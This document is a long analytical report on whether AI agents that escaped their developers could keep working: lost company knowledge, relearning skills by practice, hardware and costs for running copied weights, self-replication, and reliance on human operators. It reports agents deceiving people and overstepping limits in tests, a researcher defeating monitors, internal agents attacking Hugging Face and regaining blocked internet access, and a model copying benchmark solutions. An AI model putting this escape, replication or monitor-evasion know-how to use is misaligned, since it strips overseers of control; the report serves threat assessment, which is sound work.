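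An agent that picked one of the three offers at random would be right about a third of the time, so something about the wrong offers probably led the agents to choose them. The strongest agents, which used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, also searched less than usual. They averaged 7 to 17 tool calls on these two questions, compared with 17 to 109 on the other six, and never declined to answer. They seem to have stopped searching once they found a plausible record.

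Flawed questions may partly explain the poor results, since nobody checked whether people could answer them from the records alone. All the results come from one generated company, where each clue on a call is a single remark unrelated to the rest of the conversation. In a real company, a promise might come up several times or be too vague to use in a calculation.

### Writing the facts down

Gruenbaum and colleagues compare these hidden facts to what a new employee learns in the first weeks. They suggest giving agents a written record of the facts, which an agent could also take with it outside the organization.

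Yavin, Zadok and colleagues (2026), who also work for a vendor, Sola Security, built something similar for security work in *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain*. In their example, a security tool flags two storage folders with identical settings because anyone can read them. One contains images for a public website, so the warning is meaningless. The other contains payment data, and the company has formally accepted the risk while it works with an outside supplier. An agent can't distinguish the two cases by their settings.

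One system recovered 80 percent of 1,355 facts from six company documents. But the list of 1,355 came from other models, so it leaves out anything that all of them missed. The documents were also formal policies and reports, while many hidden facts are in chats, tickets and calls.

Yavin and colleagues also gave an agent 30 outdated security findings and access to the live systems. It noticed the contradiction in 97 percent of cases. An agent that left the organization with only the written store would have no live systems to check, so it couldn't tell which of its facts were outdated.

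### Contractors and maintainers

People new to a codebase also lack local facts, which can slow them down a great deal. Kwa and colleagues timed outside contractors and the regular maintainers on the same problems in METR's internal code in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The maintainers fixed four problems in 5 to 20 minutes each. The contractors took 69 to 113 minutes, about 5 to 18 times as long, and one of their fixes still needed changes. Measured by speed, the portability of a programmer's skill to this codebase was about 0.05 to 0.18.

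Four pairs of times are very little evidence, and missing local facts explain only part of the gap. Some contractors didn't know general tools and methods that the code used, which they could have learned anywhere. The models had learned the tools but had trouble navigating the larger codebase. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 made about 30 attempts between them and never succeeded.

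Those models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, but the contractors' times may still predict models' success better than the maintainers' times do. A task that an insider finds trivial may be long for an agent that starts without context.

### Code that passes its tests

An agent can also produce working code that a project won't accept. In August 2025, METR reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38 percent of its attempts at 18 tasks from two open-source projects. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes and found none good enough to add to the project's main code. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to finish each one. These four typically lacked adequate tests of their own, proper documentation or the right formatting.

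These failures had little to do with hidden knowledge. Both projects hold their discussions in public, and METR judged that the tasks required no private information. The agent could have learned the standards from files it could already read.

In a later study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers to judge changes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. That estimate accounts for their own inconsistency, since they also rejected 32 percent of human changes that the projects had merged. METR expected that better instructions could solve many of the problems, and noted that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback.

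By September 2026, results in public projects were much better. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 changes by five commercial coding agents and comparable human contributors for 90 days after merging. No agent's code needed more maintenance per line than the humans' code. Maintainers undid changes by one agent, Codex, at half the human rate and changes by another, Devin, at 1.3 times the human rate. But people may have given the agents easier tasks, and reviewers had already rejected the worst changes.

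Agents may still depend on the project more than people do. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that the variance between projects in the time taken to accept or reject a change was 1.76 times as large for agents as for humans. Agents' lack of local knowledge could cause this, but so could projects' differing attitudes to AI contributions.

### Code the models have not seen

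Private code allows a more direct test, because models can't have learned it from the internet. The benchmark SWE-Bench Pro includes 276 tasks from the private code of 18 start-ups and 731 from public projects. The table compares the percentages of each set that models solved. The 2025 scores come from Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). The 2026 public scores come from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. The 2026 private scores are Scale's results as reproduced in *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by Morph, a company that sells coding tools.

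| Model | Year of result | Public code | Private code | Private ÷ public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 23.1 | 14.9 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 59.1 | 43.4 | 0.73 |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0 | 44.7 | 0.81 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9 | 47.1 | 0.91 |

The best private score almost tripled in a year, and the relative drop from public to private code seems to have shrunk. Claude Opus 5.5 has since reached 89.9 percent on the public tasks using its developer's own scaffold, but Morph lists no private score for it, so the gap may have changed again. Morph also shows much larger drops for some older models, but the one for GPT-5, from 41.8 to 14.9 percent, is misleading because it compares a newer public score with the private score from 2025.

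The last column is only a rough guide to portability, because the public and private tasks differ and may not be equally hard. Each private score also has a margin of error of up to about six points. Some agents could also cheat. One user found that Claude Opus 4.6 had looked up the official solution in the code's stored history in about a fifth of 100 tasks.

When models do worse on private code, the cause may be something other than missing internal knowledge. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that models may do better on public code because they have seen the tasks, or because they know the projects and their conventions. An agent that left its company would keep this familiarity, since it is stored in the weights, and much of the software it worked with outside would be public.

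The benchmark also removes much of the hidden knowledge that a real task would involve, because experts write out the requirements for the agent. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the public tasks are broken. In some of these, the tests enforce requirements that the instructions leave out and that nobody could reasonably infer, so the task measures whether the agent knows what the original programmers had in mind.

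Large companies' code may be harder than the start-ups' code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes two private repositories averaging more than 100,000 source files, compared with 3,000 in its open-source ones. *Pomona* (2026) reports that an agent of the same name produced 39 changes in three months inside the financial data company Bloomberg, with largely positive results. But 26 of them fixed violations of a standard set of style rules, work that requires almost no knowledge of Bloomberg.

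### Facts about a firm and data useful anywhere

Knowing about the promise to Dovewood Analytics would not help an agent rent machines or earn money from strangers. Knowledge about a firm is mainly useful for goals that concern that firm, such as doing its billing, competing with it or attacking it. For example, an agent that knew who approved payments and which security warnings the staff ignored would find it easier to deceive the staff.

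Other data keeps its value outside the company. An unpublished method for training AI models could help any developer with the hardware to use it, and a research result could save another laboratory months of work. Criminals could use customers' payment details without knowing anything else about the company. An agent can copy all of this as files, and the company may not notice, because it still has the originals. Text also takes up little space, so the transcripts of 3,506 calls would be tiny compared with the weights of a large model.

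Some records belong in both groups. Dovewood's urgent tickets and the end date of its contract are facts about one company's customer, but a competitor could use them to time a better offer. These facts would soon lose their value, and a training method would lose its value once other developers had discovered it. A copied method would also be of little use to an agent with no hardware to train on and no buyer.

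Losing facts about the firm is therefore the less important of the two losses for most escaped agents. Data that is useful anywhere could make an agent more effective outside than its weights alone would, if the agent had access to the data before it left.

An agent that moved into another organization would start without the knowledge that only that organization holds. If it broke into a company's systems and could run code, it could probably list the largest customers or total the unpaid invoices, since the rules for such tasks are easy to state. But it could easily rely on the wrong forecast or an expired offer, and staff might then investigate the account it was using. New employees and lawfully deployed agents know just as little at first, but they can ask a colleague without arousing suspicion.

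## Whether an agent can relearn working methods by practice

An agent that leaves its organization may lose instructions as well as facts. Companies that rely on agents write down how to do recurring jobs, including which tool to run first, what format a report needs and what to check before finishing. They often keep these instructions in skill files, of which Yahoo has 87. An escaped copy without the files would have to work out the methods again with nobody to teach it.

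In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 87 tasks in eight fields, each with and without human-written skill files. They rejected any file that gave away an answer. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, the files raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. An agent that lost its files would therefore have a portability of about 0.67 on these tasks.

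The files help mostly by supplying specific details that a model wouldn't think of. Agents' success at identifying flood-prone rivers rose from 1.9 to 68.5 percent when they had a file containing the US Geological Survey's standard statistical method. Long manuals added only 0.7 points. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the files than without them.

### Files that models write for themselves

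Li and colleagues also asked three agents to write their own skill files. One session of the model inspected the task and wrote a file without attempting a solution, and a fresh session then tried the task with that file. Success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no file. *SoK*, a survey of skill files by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that the first version of the study, from February 2026, found a drop of 1.3 points.

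Bad advice explains only part of the drop. In two of the scaffolds, the agent never looked at the file in 10 of the 12 attempts the researchers examined. In the third, writing the file sometimes left the agent without time to finish the task. When agents used their files, they tended to trust them too much. One model wrote that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimeters, and the agents that followed it calculated a mass 1,000 times too small or too large for the test. The researchers later changed the test to accept millimeters as well. The model could not have noticed such problems, because it wrote the file before anyone had tried the task.

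### Learning from failed attempts

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, let the agent practice. It begins with a file that names the task and gives only generic advice, then repeats six steps:

1. It runs a practice task with the current file and reads the record of the attempt.
2. It looks for the cause of each failure.
3. It writes one or two revised files, and states what each change should fix and what result would prove it wrong.
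4. It tests each revised file.
5. A separate reviewer, which hasn't seen the agent's reasoning, rejects files that change nothing important, that agents never open or that don't work as written.
6. The agent chooses a file to build on, or stops. It can normally write four revised files in total.

One task was to export the parts of a 3D scene. On the first attempt, each part passed its test, but a file that combined several parts failed. The agent worked out that it had grouped and positioned the parts wrongly, and added to the skill file a short program that did both correctly. The revised skill file passed all five final tests, all of which the original had failed.

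OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did all the work, including the revisions, so the agent got no help from a stronger model. The final tests used 83 SkillsBench tasks, with data and file names that differed from those in the practice versions.

| Skill file | Success rate | Change from no file | Share of the human files' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | – | – |
| Model-written, no practice | 42.9% | −2.6 points | None |
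| Human-written | 56.4% | +10.9 points | 100% |
| After practice | 60.7% | +15.2 points | 139% |

The last figure comes from dividing the two gains:

share recovered = (60.7 − 45.5) ÷ (56.4 − 45.5) = 15.2 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 1.39

When an agent moves from a setting with the human files to one without them, its portability starts at 0.81 and rises to 1.08 after practice. Practice also did better than the human files when Tao and colleagues changed the model or the scaffold.

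Some of the gain came from the agent improving how it practices. It follows written instructions for revising skill files, and before the main test it used the same six steps to improve those instructions. With the original instructions, practice raised success to 55.9 percent, a gain still 95 percent as large as the one from the human files.

Practice was cheap. The agents read an average of 8.7 million tokens per task and wrote 66,000. Most of what they read was repeated text, which providers bill at a discount. Improving the instructions cost about as much as practicing 11 tasks, but the agent had to do it only once. Tao and colleagues give no price in dollars, but an earlier method used a similar number of tokens in their tests. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced that method, reports a cost of about $4 per task with Claude Opus 4.6.

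### Where human files were still better

Results varied widely between fields. Human files did better than practice in cybersecurity (68.6 percent against 51.4), natural science (67.1 against 57.1) and finance (37.8 against 26.7). In finance, the agent did slightly worse after practice than with no file. Most of practice's overall lead came from five mathematics tasks, where it scored 92 percent and the human files 40. On the other 78 tasks, practice led by only about 1.2 points, so it is safer to say that it matched the human files than that it beat them.

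Practice also didn't restore the same abilities. The agent never solved some tasks without a file but solved them at least 40 percent of the time with a human one. On these tasks, it averaged 58.5 percent with the human files and 29.2 percent with practice. This comparison favors the human files because Tao and colleagues chose the tasks by how well those files did. Practice made up for the shortfall on other tasks, including 19 that the agent had never solved with or without a human file. An escaped agent might therefore regain its old success rate but still be unable to do some of its old work.

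Practice worked better in the SkillEvolver experiments. In each round, four agents attempted a practice task using different strategies, and another agent compared the successes with the failures and revised the file. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 29.9 percent of the time with no file and 43.6 percent with files written by people. Its success rate rose to 48.2 percent after one round of practice and 56.9 percent after two. But when Tao and colleagues tried the same method with GPT-6 Luna, it succeeded 54.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than it did with files written by people.

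Practice can also teach the wrong rule. In one SkillEvolver case, the agent practiced on a medical form and learned to leave a field blank if the instructions didn't mention it. The final test was a court form on which it had to tick "no" in several such fields. The agent passed all four attempts without a skill file but failed all five with the one that came from its practice. More practice on the medical form only strengthened the rule.

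### Tasks that an agent can repeat and score

In both experiments, the agent could attempt a task repeatedly from a fresh start, and an automatic test showed whether it had succeeded. It could also read the practice tasks' tests and model solutions, which are rarely available in real work. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only where an automatic score is reliable.

An escaped agent could meet these conditions for much of programming. It can write a program, run it and see whether it works. Speed is even easier to score. After practice, GPT-6 Luna with a skill file made three programs for graphics chips run an average of 1.62 times as fast as the standard versions, compared with 1.02 times without the file.

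The conditions are much harder to meet when people judge the work. An agent that relied on an automated judge as lenient as the one tested on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects would often learn that bad work was good. It could wait for real clients to respond instead, but they might take days, give no reason for a rejection or never offer it a similar job again.

### When instructions make little difference

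Losing skill files may barely reduce an agent's performance in some kinds of work. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 180 attempts by an agent at 15 cybersecurity exercises. The agent succeeded 77.8 percent of the time with almost no instructions and 86.7 percent of the time with the fullest set, which was about 36,000 tokens long. The 8.9-point difference could easily be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6, a range that includes the average gain in SkillsBench.

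The agent already did well without instructions, which may have left them little room to help. Chacko and colleagues can't rule this out, but they favor the explanation that the agent's tools gave it fast, precise and consistent feedback, so it could correct its own mistakes during the task. Cybersecurity itself is probably not the reason, because human-written files raised success by 18.9 points on SkillsBench's cybersecurity tasks.

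If Chacko and colleagues are right about feedback, an escaped agent would need its old instructions less for work that gives quick, clear feedback, and could relearn them faster. Where feedback is slow or vague, it would need those instructions more and have more trouble relearning them.

### Memory in a new environment

An agent can also learn on the job by keeping records of its earlier attempts. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four environments, such as a software project and a financial database. They scored its first attempts at each task before letting it learn from them. The model succeeded 28.8 percent of the time without a memory and 49.4 percent of the time when it could see its earlier successful attempts.

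A few examples made a large difference. In the software project, a version of the memory that held only about three earlier tasks raised success from 13.4 to 35.6 percent. The agents spent less time looking things up, but they also became careless. In the database environment, they increasingly submitted answers without first running a query to check them.

Memories help agents much less outside the environment they came from. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on six sets of programming tasks, each time giving them only memories from the other sets. GPT-5-mini solved 56.0 percent of tasks within three tries, up from 52.3 percent. This gain of 3.7 points is far below the 20.6 points that Mirtaheri and colleagues found when the memories came from the same environment, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

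The 3.7-point gain came from memories written as general lessons, such as testing a small fix before submitting it. Raw records of commands and their results added only 1.1 points and lowered the score on two of the six sets. In one case, an agent copied a command from an old record, and it failed because the software no longer accepted one of the settings. Most of the benefit from general lessons came from good working habits, and only 5.5 percent came from reusing a particular programming technique.

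Other studies also find that memories help only when the new work resembles the old. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), lessons from 16 practice tasks raised success on 86 unseen tasks by 9 to 17 points, but only where the agent was still making the kind of mistake the lessons corrected. *MemTransfer* (2026) tested six forms of memory in a warehouse. Agents that did well from their original starting point could do much worse when conditions changed, and they had trouble telling which remembered routes were out of date. So an escaped agent would do better to take general lessons with it than a full record of its old job, unless it planned to do the same job elsewhere.

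### How fast an agent could recover

A simple formula describes recovery through practice:

success after n rounds = C − (C − S) × (1 − g)ⁿ

S is the agent's success when it arrives in the new setting, C is the highest success it can reach there through practice, and g is the share of the remaining gap that each round of practice closes. The billing agent repaired 40 of 50 faults in its old setting and 20 in its new one. If practice could eventually bring it to 44, and each round closed half the remaining gap, it would repair 32 faults after one round, 38 after two and 41 after three. It would regain 90 percent of its old performance, or 36 repairs, in the second round.

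The experiments fit this pattern of large early gains, though none tests the formula properly. SkillEvolver's first round added 18.3 points and its second added 8.7. Tao and colleagues varied the number of revised files on a subset of tasks where practice had already worked well. The agent's success rate rose from 12.5 to 47.5 percent with one revised file, and up to seven more files added another 35 points.

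If C is too low, the agent never fully recovers. If practice could have brought the billing agent to 34 repairs at most, it would never have reached 36, however fast it learned. Hidden knowledge could cause such a limit, since practice can't reveal a promise that a salesperson made on a call the agent can't hear.

Recovery time depends on how many rounds the agent needs and how long each one lasts, and feedback affects both. Two rounds might take the billing agent an afternoon if it can test its repairs in an hour, but they will take at least two months if it has to wait for customers to complain about their monthly bills. Unclear feedback also makes g smaller, because the agent can't tell which of its changes helped.

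Copies that practice in parallel can shorten each round, but they can't run the rounds at the same time, because each revision depends on the results of the previous one. They also can't make a customer's monthly bill arrive sooner. Once one copy has learned something, the rest can use it immediately. *Synergy* (2026) describes a new agent whose results on similar tasks improved at once when it was given the experience of earlier runs.

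Mistakes also have far more serious consequences outside an experiment. A benchmark resets the machine after every failed attempt, but an escaped agent could lose money or an account, or give itself away. In the *Synergy* test, when the agent had no earlier experience to draw on, about one in five tasks ended worse than if it had done nothing. An agent could recover from hundreds of such mistakes while practicing programming on its own machine, but from very few while learning to deal with a bank.

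## Permissions, accounts and computing hardware

An agent can relearn a working method by practicing it, but its access to accounts and servers depends on whoever owns them. An agent outside its organization can get that access only if the owner grants it, sells it or fails to stop the agent from taking it, and the owner can revoke it later.

Hardware is also harder to take unnoticed than documents, because computing costs money and a theft tends to show up on the owner's bill. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 outside attackers stole one of its API keys, a kind of password that lets a program use a commercial model, and used up a substantial amount of credit.

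### Agents inside four AI companies

An agent that still works for its developer already has accounts and hardware. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR examined whether such agents could start a rogue deployment and keep it going. From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored its agents.

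METR's *Progress Report* (2026) groups its findings under means, motive and opportunity. The agents did a significant amount of the companies' engineering, which requires access to code and machines. When results were easy to check, they finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

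Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

The evidence on agents' opportunity to misbehave was mixed. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behavior, though its quality varied. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Current models similarly write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so METR judged that they would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

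METR concluded from this evidence that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not highly robust ones. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

The pilot had some weaknesses as an independent check. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its private information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

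The conclusion may also be out of date. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second report had appeared by early December. METR has published two narrower assessments, both of Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's written report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight".

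METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but it covers the speed of research, not rogue deployments. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, an assessment from March is a poor guide to what agents could do in December.

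Evidence about agents' permissions may become more regular. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the research organization GovAI, reports that the heads of leading AI companies have committed to hosting evaluators with access much like an employee's. GovAI recommends that these evaluators examine the permissions of internal agents and publish detailed reports at least every three months.

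### Access that the developer had not given

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests entered Hugging Face's systems using access that OpenAI had not given them. About 700 agents took part, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI took about a week to notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack was at its height from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had found and contained an intrusion. Forlini reports that OpenAI, still unaware of its agents' role, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and it linked its agents to the attack on July 20.

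Once OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, it could act quickly. OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated and encrypted the research model chiefly responsible and barred researchers from using it. An earlier attempt to restrict the agents was less successful. After an outage in early July, OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials but did not yet understand the extent of the agents' activity, and the agents regained internet access within days. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

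In its public posts about the incident, OpenAI neither reports nor rules out that any model weights left the company. The known attack came from agents that ran on OpenAI's hardware and pooled the computing power of tests that were supposed to be separate. The incident is therefore only weak evidence that an agent could find its own hardware.

The law can restrict an agent through its developer. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September, asking a court to bar the company and its agents from using other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI says the lawsuit is "completely without merit". Such an order would give OpenAI a reason to control its agents more tightly, but nobody could enforce it directly against an escaped copy. A court would have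 to act against whoever was renting machines to the copy, if anyone could find out who that was.

### The memory that one copy needs

The main obstacle to running copied weights is memory. AI chips have their own fast memory, and for a model to run at a useful speed, the chips together have to hold all of its weights. The amount required is

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes (GB) of memory. A server with eight 80 GB chips, such as Nvidia's H100, has 640 GB, so the copy would need two of them. One newer server is enough, since eight H200 chips, at 141 GB each, have 1,128 GB, and eight B300 chips, at 288 GB each, have about 2,300 GB.

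A trillion parameters is a realistic size. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion, slightly too many to fit on the older server at one byte each. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB and fits on the older server, often with little loss of quality. Moonshot released a later version, Kimi K2 Thinking, in roughly this form, at about 600 GB.

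Leading American companies keep the sizes of their best models secret, and some may be much larger. A model with five trillion parameters would need 5,000 GB of memory at one byte per parameter, which would take three of the 2,300 GB servers with a very fast connection between them. Such a group is harder to rent than a single server, and much harder to assemble from machines that belong to different owners.

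Renting enough hardware for one copy is affordable for a small business. In 2025, cloud companies typically charged about $2 to $4 an hour for an H100. If an H200 costs $4 an hour, then a server with eight of them costs

8 × $4 × 730 hours ≈ $23,400 a month

To pay for this with freelance jobs at $500 each, an escaped agent would need about 47 satisfied clients a month. At the 15.8 percent success rate that Claude Fable 5 reached on the Remote Labor Index, that would take about 300 attempts. The agent could make that many attempts, since one server can run several agents at once, but about 250 would leave the client dissatisfied. Any of those clients might complain to the website where the agent found the work, and the website could then close the agent's account.

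### From one copy to thousands

One copy of the weights can serve many agents, because a server can work on several agents' requests at once. Each agent also needs memory for the text it is working from. The table assumes 7 GB per agent and shows how many agents would fit on one server alongside a trillion-parameter model, ignoring the memory that other software needs.

| Eight-chip server | Total memory | Left after 1,000 GB of weights | Agents at 7 GB each |
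|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 GB | None; the weights don't fit | 0 |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 128 GB | 18 |
| B300 | 2,304 GB | 1,304 GB | 186 |

Memory sets these upper limits. The agents also share the chips' processing power, so each would work more slowly with 186 agents on one server than with 18.

A developer can run thousands of agents, but an escaped copy would need 56 H200 servers to run 1,000, at a cost of about $1.3 million a month. The 700 agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face would need 39 servers, at about $0.9 million a month, if their model were this size. An agent might cover such bills for a time by selling its weights, but a customer that wants 448 chips will probably face more questions than one that wants eight.

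Portability can therefore look very different for one agent and for a whole group. Suppose that a developer runs 10,000 agents on some kind of work, while an escaped copy runs 18 on a single server. If each escaped agent does 90 percent as well as before, portability is 0.9 for the individual agent. For the group as a whole, it is

(18 × 0.9) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.0016

The second figure matters more for goals that require a lot of labor, such as competing with the developer in research. Eighteen agents may be plenty for breaking into one badly protected company or deceiving one person.

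An escaped agent could reduce its need for hardware by using a smaller model. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 70 GB at one byte per parameter and fits on a single H100, and the agent could give it the notes and skill files from its old job. But the smaller model would probably lack some of the general ability that was the agent's main advantage.

An agent could also leave its weights behind and pay to use a commercial model. It would then need only an account and an ordinary computer. A key stolen from METR gave the attackers this kind of access. But the company that serves the model can inspect the requests and close the account.

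### Whether escaped agents could multiply

An escaped agent could try to close the gap in numbers by using its income to rent more machines and put more agents to work on them. METR's 2024 analysis found no decisive barrier to this, but its authors disagreed about how likely it was. METR gave the threat lower priority in its later work.

One reason for doubt is that many things have to go right. Suppose that replication on a large scale takes six steps, such as opening accounts, earning money and avoiding shutdown, and that an agent has a 70 percent chance of managing each. If the steps are independent, its chance of managing all six is

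0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12

This probably understates the risk, because the steps are not independent. An agent that can manage one step is more likely to manage the others, and an agent that fails can often try again. But some failures would alert the people trying to stop it, making every later step harder.

Researchers have since tested many of the steps separately. Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, acquiring model weights, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping them running for a long time. The tasks include signing up for a cloud computing account, passing a simple identity check, and creating a copy that can make further copies. The researchers tested five leading models in 2025. None posed a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of the components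 and were improving rapidly.

Later that year, METR judged that particular models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by replicating, because they could not yet work alone for long enough. miclchen reports in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* that METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at about 2 hours 40 minutes, well below what rogue replication would require. Such arguments get weaker as models improve. Testers may also underestimate a model if they fail to bring out everything it can do.

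Models have improved a great deal since then. In May 2026 Palisade Research published an experiment in which an Anthropic model replicated in 81 percent of attempts. The conditions were favorable, because the researchers told the agents to replicate and gave them poorly secured target machines with chips that could run a model. An escaped agent would have to find such machines itself, and their owners could disconnect them.

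The time horizons of public models have also grown. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had earlier treated a horizon of about 40 hours as the level that rogue replication would require. If the trend continues, public models will reach it in

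3.6 × log₂(40 ÷ 27) ≈ 2 months

The two sets of tasks differ, so the real date could be earlier or later. Either way, the argument that models can't yet work alone for long enough will soon be little reassurance.

A long time horizon would still not be enough, because METR's tasks are mostly about software and have answers a program can check. To rent a server under a false identity for a year, an agent would need other people to keep believing it. It would also need to be stealthy and predict an opponent's moves, which were among the agents' weakest skills when METR assessed them in early 2026.

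## How much the agents depend on human operators

Inside a company, people make up for much of an agent's poor judgment. In the billing example, an engineer decides that the double charges are worth fixing, passes on the finance team's remark about March, and points out that the agent is searching the wrong part of the code. The engineer then reviews the fix, approves it for the live system, and restarts the test machine if it fails. Operators therefore choose goals, supply facts, correct errors, judge results, approve actions and repair systems. An escaped agent would have to do these jobs itself, find someone else to do them, or manage without them.

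### Who could replace the operators

| Operators' job | A hired stranger | Another AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | Could do it, but may want something else | Could set a broad aim; less reliable at choosing the next step |
| Supplying facts | Only public facts, or things the stranger can go and look at | Only facts in records that it can read |
| Correcting errors | Only with knowledge of the work | Yes, where a program can test the work |
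| Judging results | Only with knowledge of the work | Too lenient where no program can test the work |
| Approving actions | Unnecessary once the agent has escaped | Unnecessary, though a second opinion could prevent mistakes |
| Repairing systems | Yes, for hardware | Yes, for most software |

Approval is the easiest form of human involvement for an agent to do without, because an agent outside its company's controls no longer has to ask for it. But the agent would lose some protection from its own mistakes, since the person who approves a payment may also notice that the amount is wrong.

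Humans still choose most of the goals. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's own research agents by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks, and finds that high-level planning made up a minimal share. But that share is measured in tokens, and deciding to drop a project takes far fewer tokens than writing its code, so planning's share would look small even if agents made many such decisions.

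An escaped agent would presumably already have a broad aim, such as earning money without attracting attention. It would have more trouble with the many smaller choices needed to achieve it. Anthropic tested such choices by taking difficult moments from real research sessions and comparing Claude's next step with the human researcher's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. "Matched" could mean that Claude chose the same step or that its step was at least as good. If it means the latter, Claude chose a worse step than the researcher only about a third of the time in April 2026.

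Strangers would make poorer operators than the company's engineers. In the Claude Code sessions, Claude did more work per instruction when the user knew more about the subject. But Anthropic also found that people in every major occupation succeed at coding tasks, so a hired helper could be of some use without being a programmer.

People who judge results are harder to replace. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight cases in which OpenAI and academic partners had agents update old scientific programs. The agents could repair the programs and make them faster, but much of the human work shifted to checking that the results were right. An AI judge might not check results well, since the one tested on the Remote Labor Index was far too lenient.

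Agents have gone furthest in taking over repairs. OpenAI reports that in 2026 fewer researchers attended the office hours that several teams held to help with broken experiments, and that one team stopped holding them. Requests also fell in one of the main internal support channels, and they apparently didn't move to another channel run by people. These agents worked inside OpenAI, where they could presumably read the code they were repairing. An escaped agent could also read the code when repairing its own scaffold or public software. It couldn't replace a failed chip, but a cloud company's technicians do that for any paying customer.

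### What the companies' figures count

AI companies publish figures on how much people still steer their agents, but the figures measure different things. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generates three-quarters of Google's new code, which human developers then review.

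Both figures can be high because one counts changes and the other counts code. Suppose that agents draft 100 changes of 100 lines each, and that a person rewrites five lines in 88 of them. The person has written 440 of the 10,000 lines, so AI wrote 95.6 percent of the code even though 88 percent of the changes needed a human. If a single wrong line would have stopped a change from working, the share of changes that needed a human is the better guide to how the agents would do alone.

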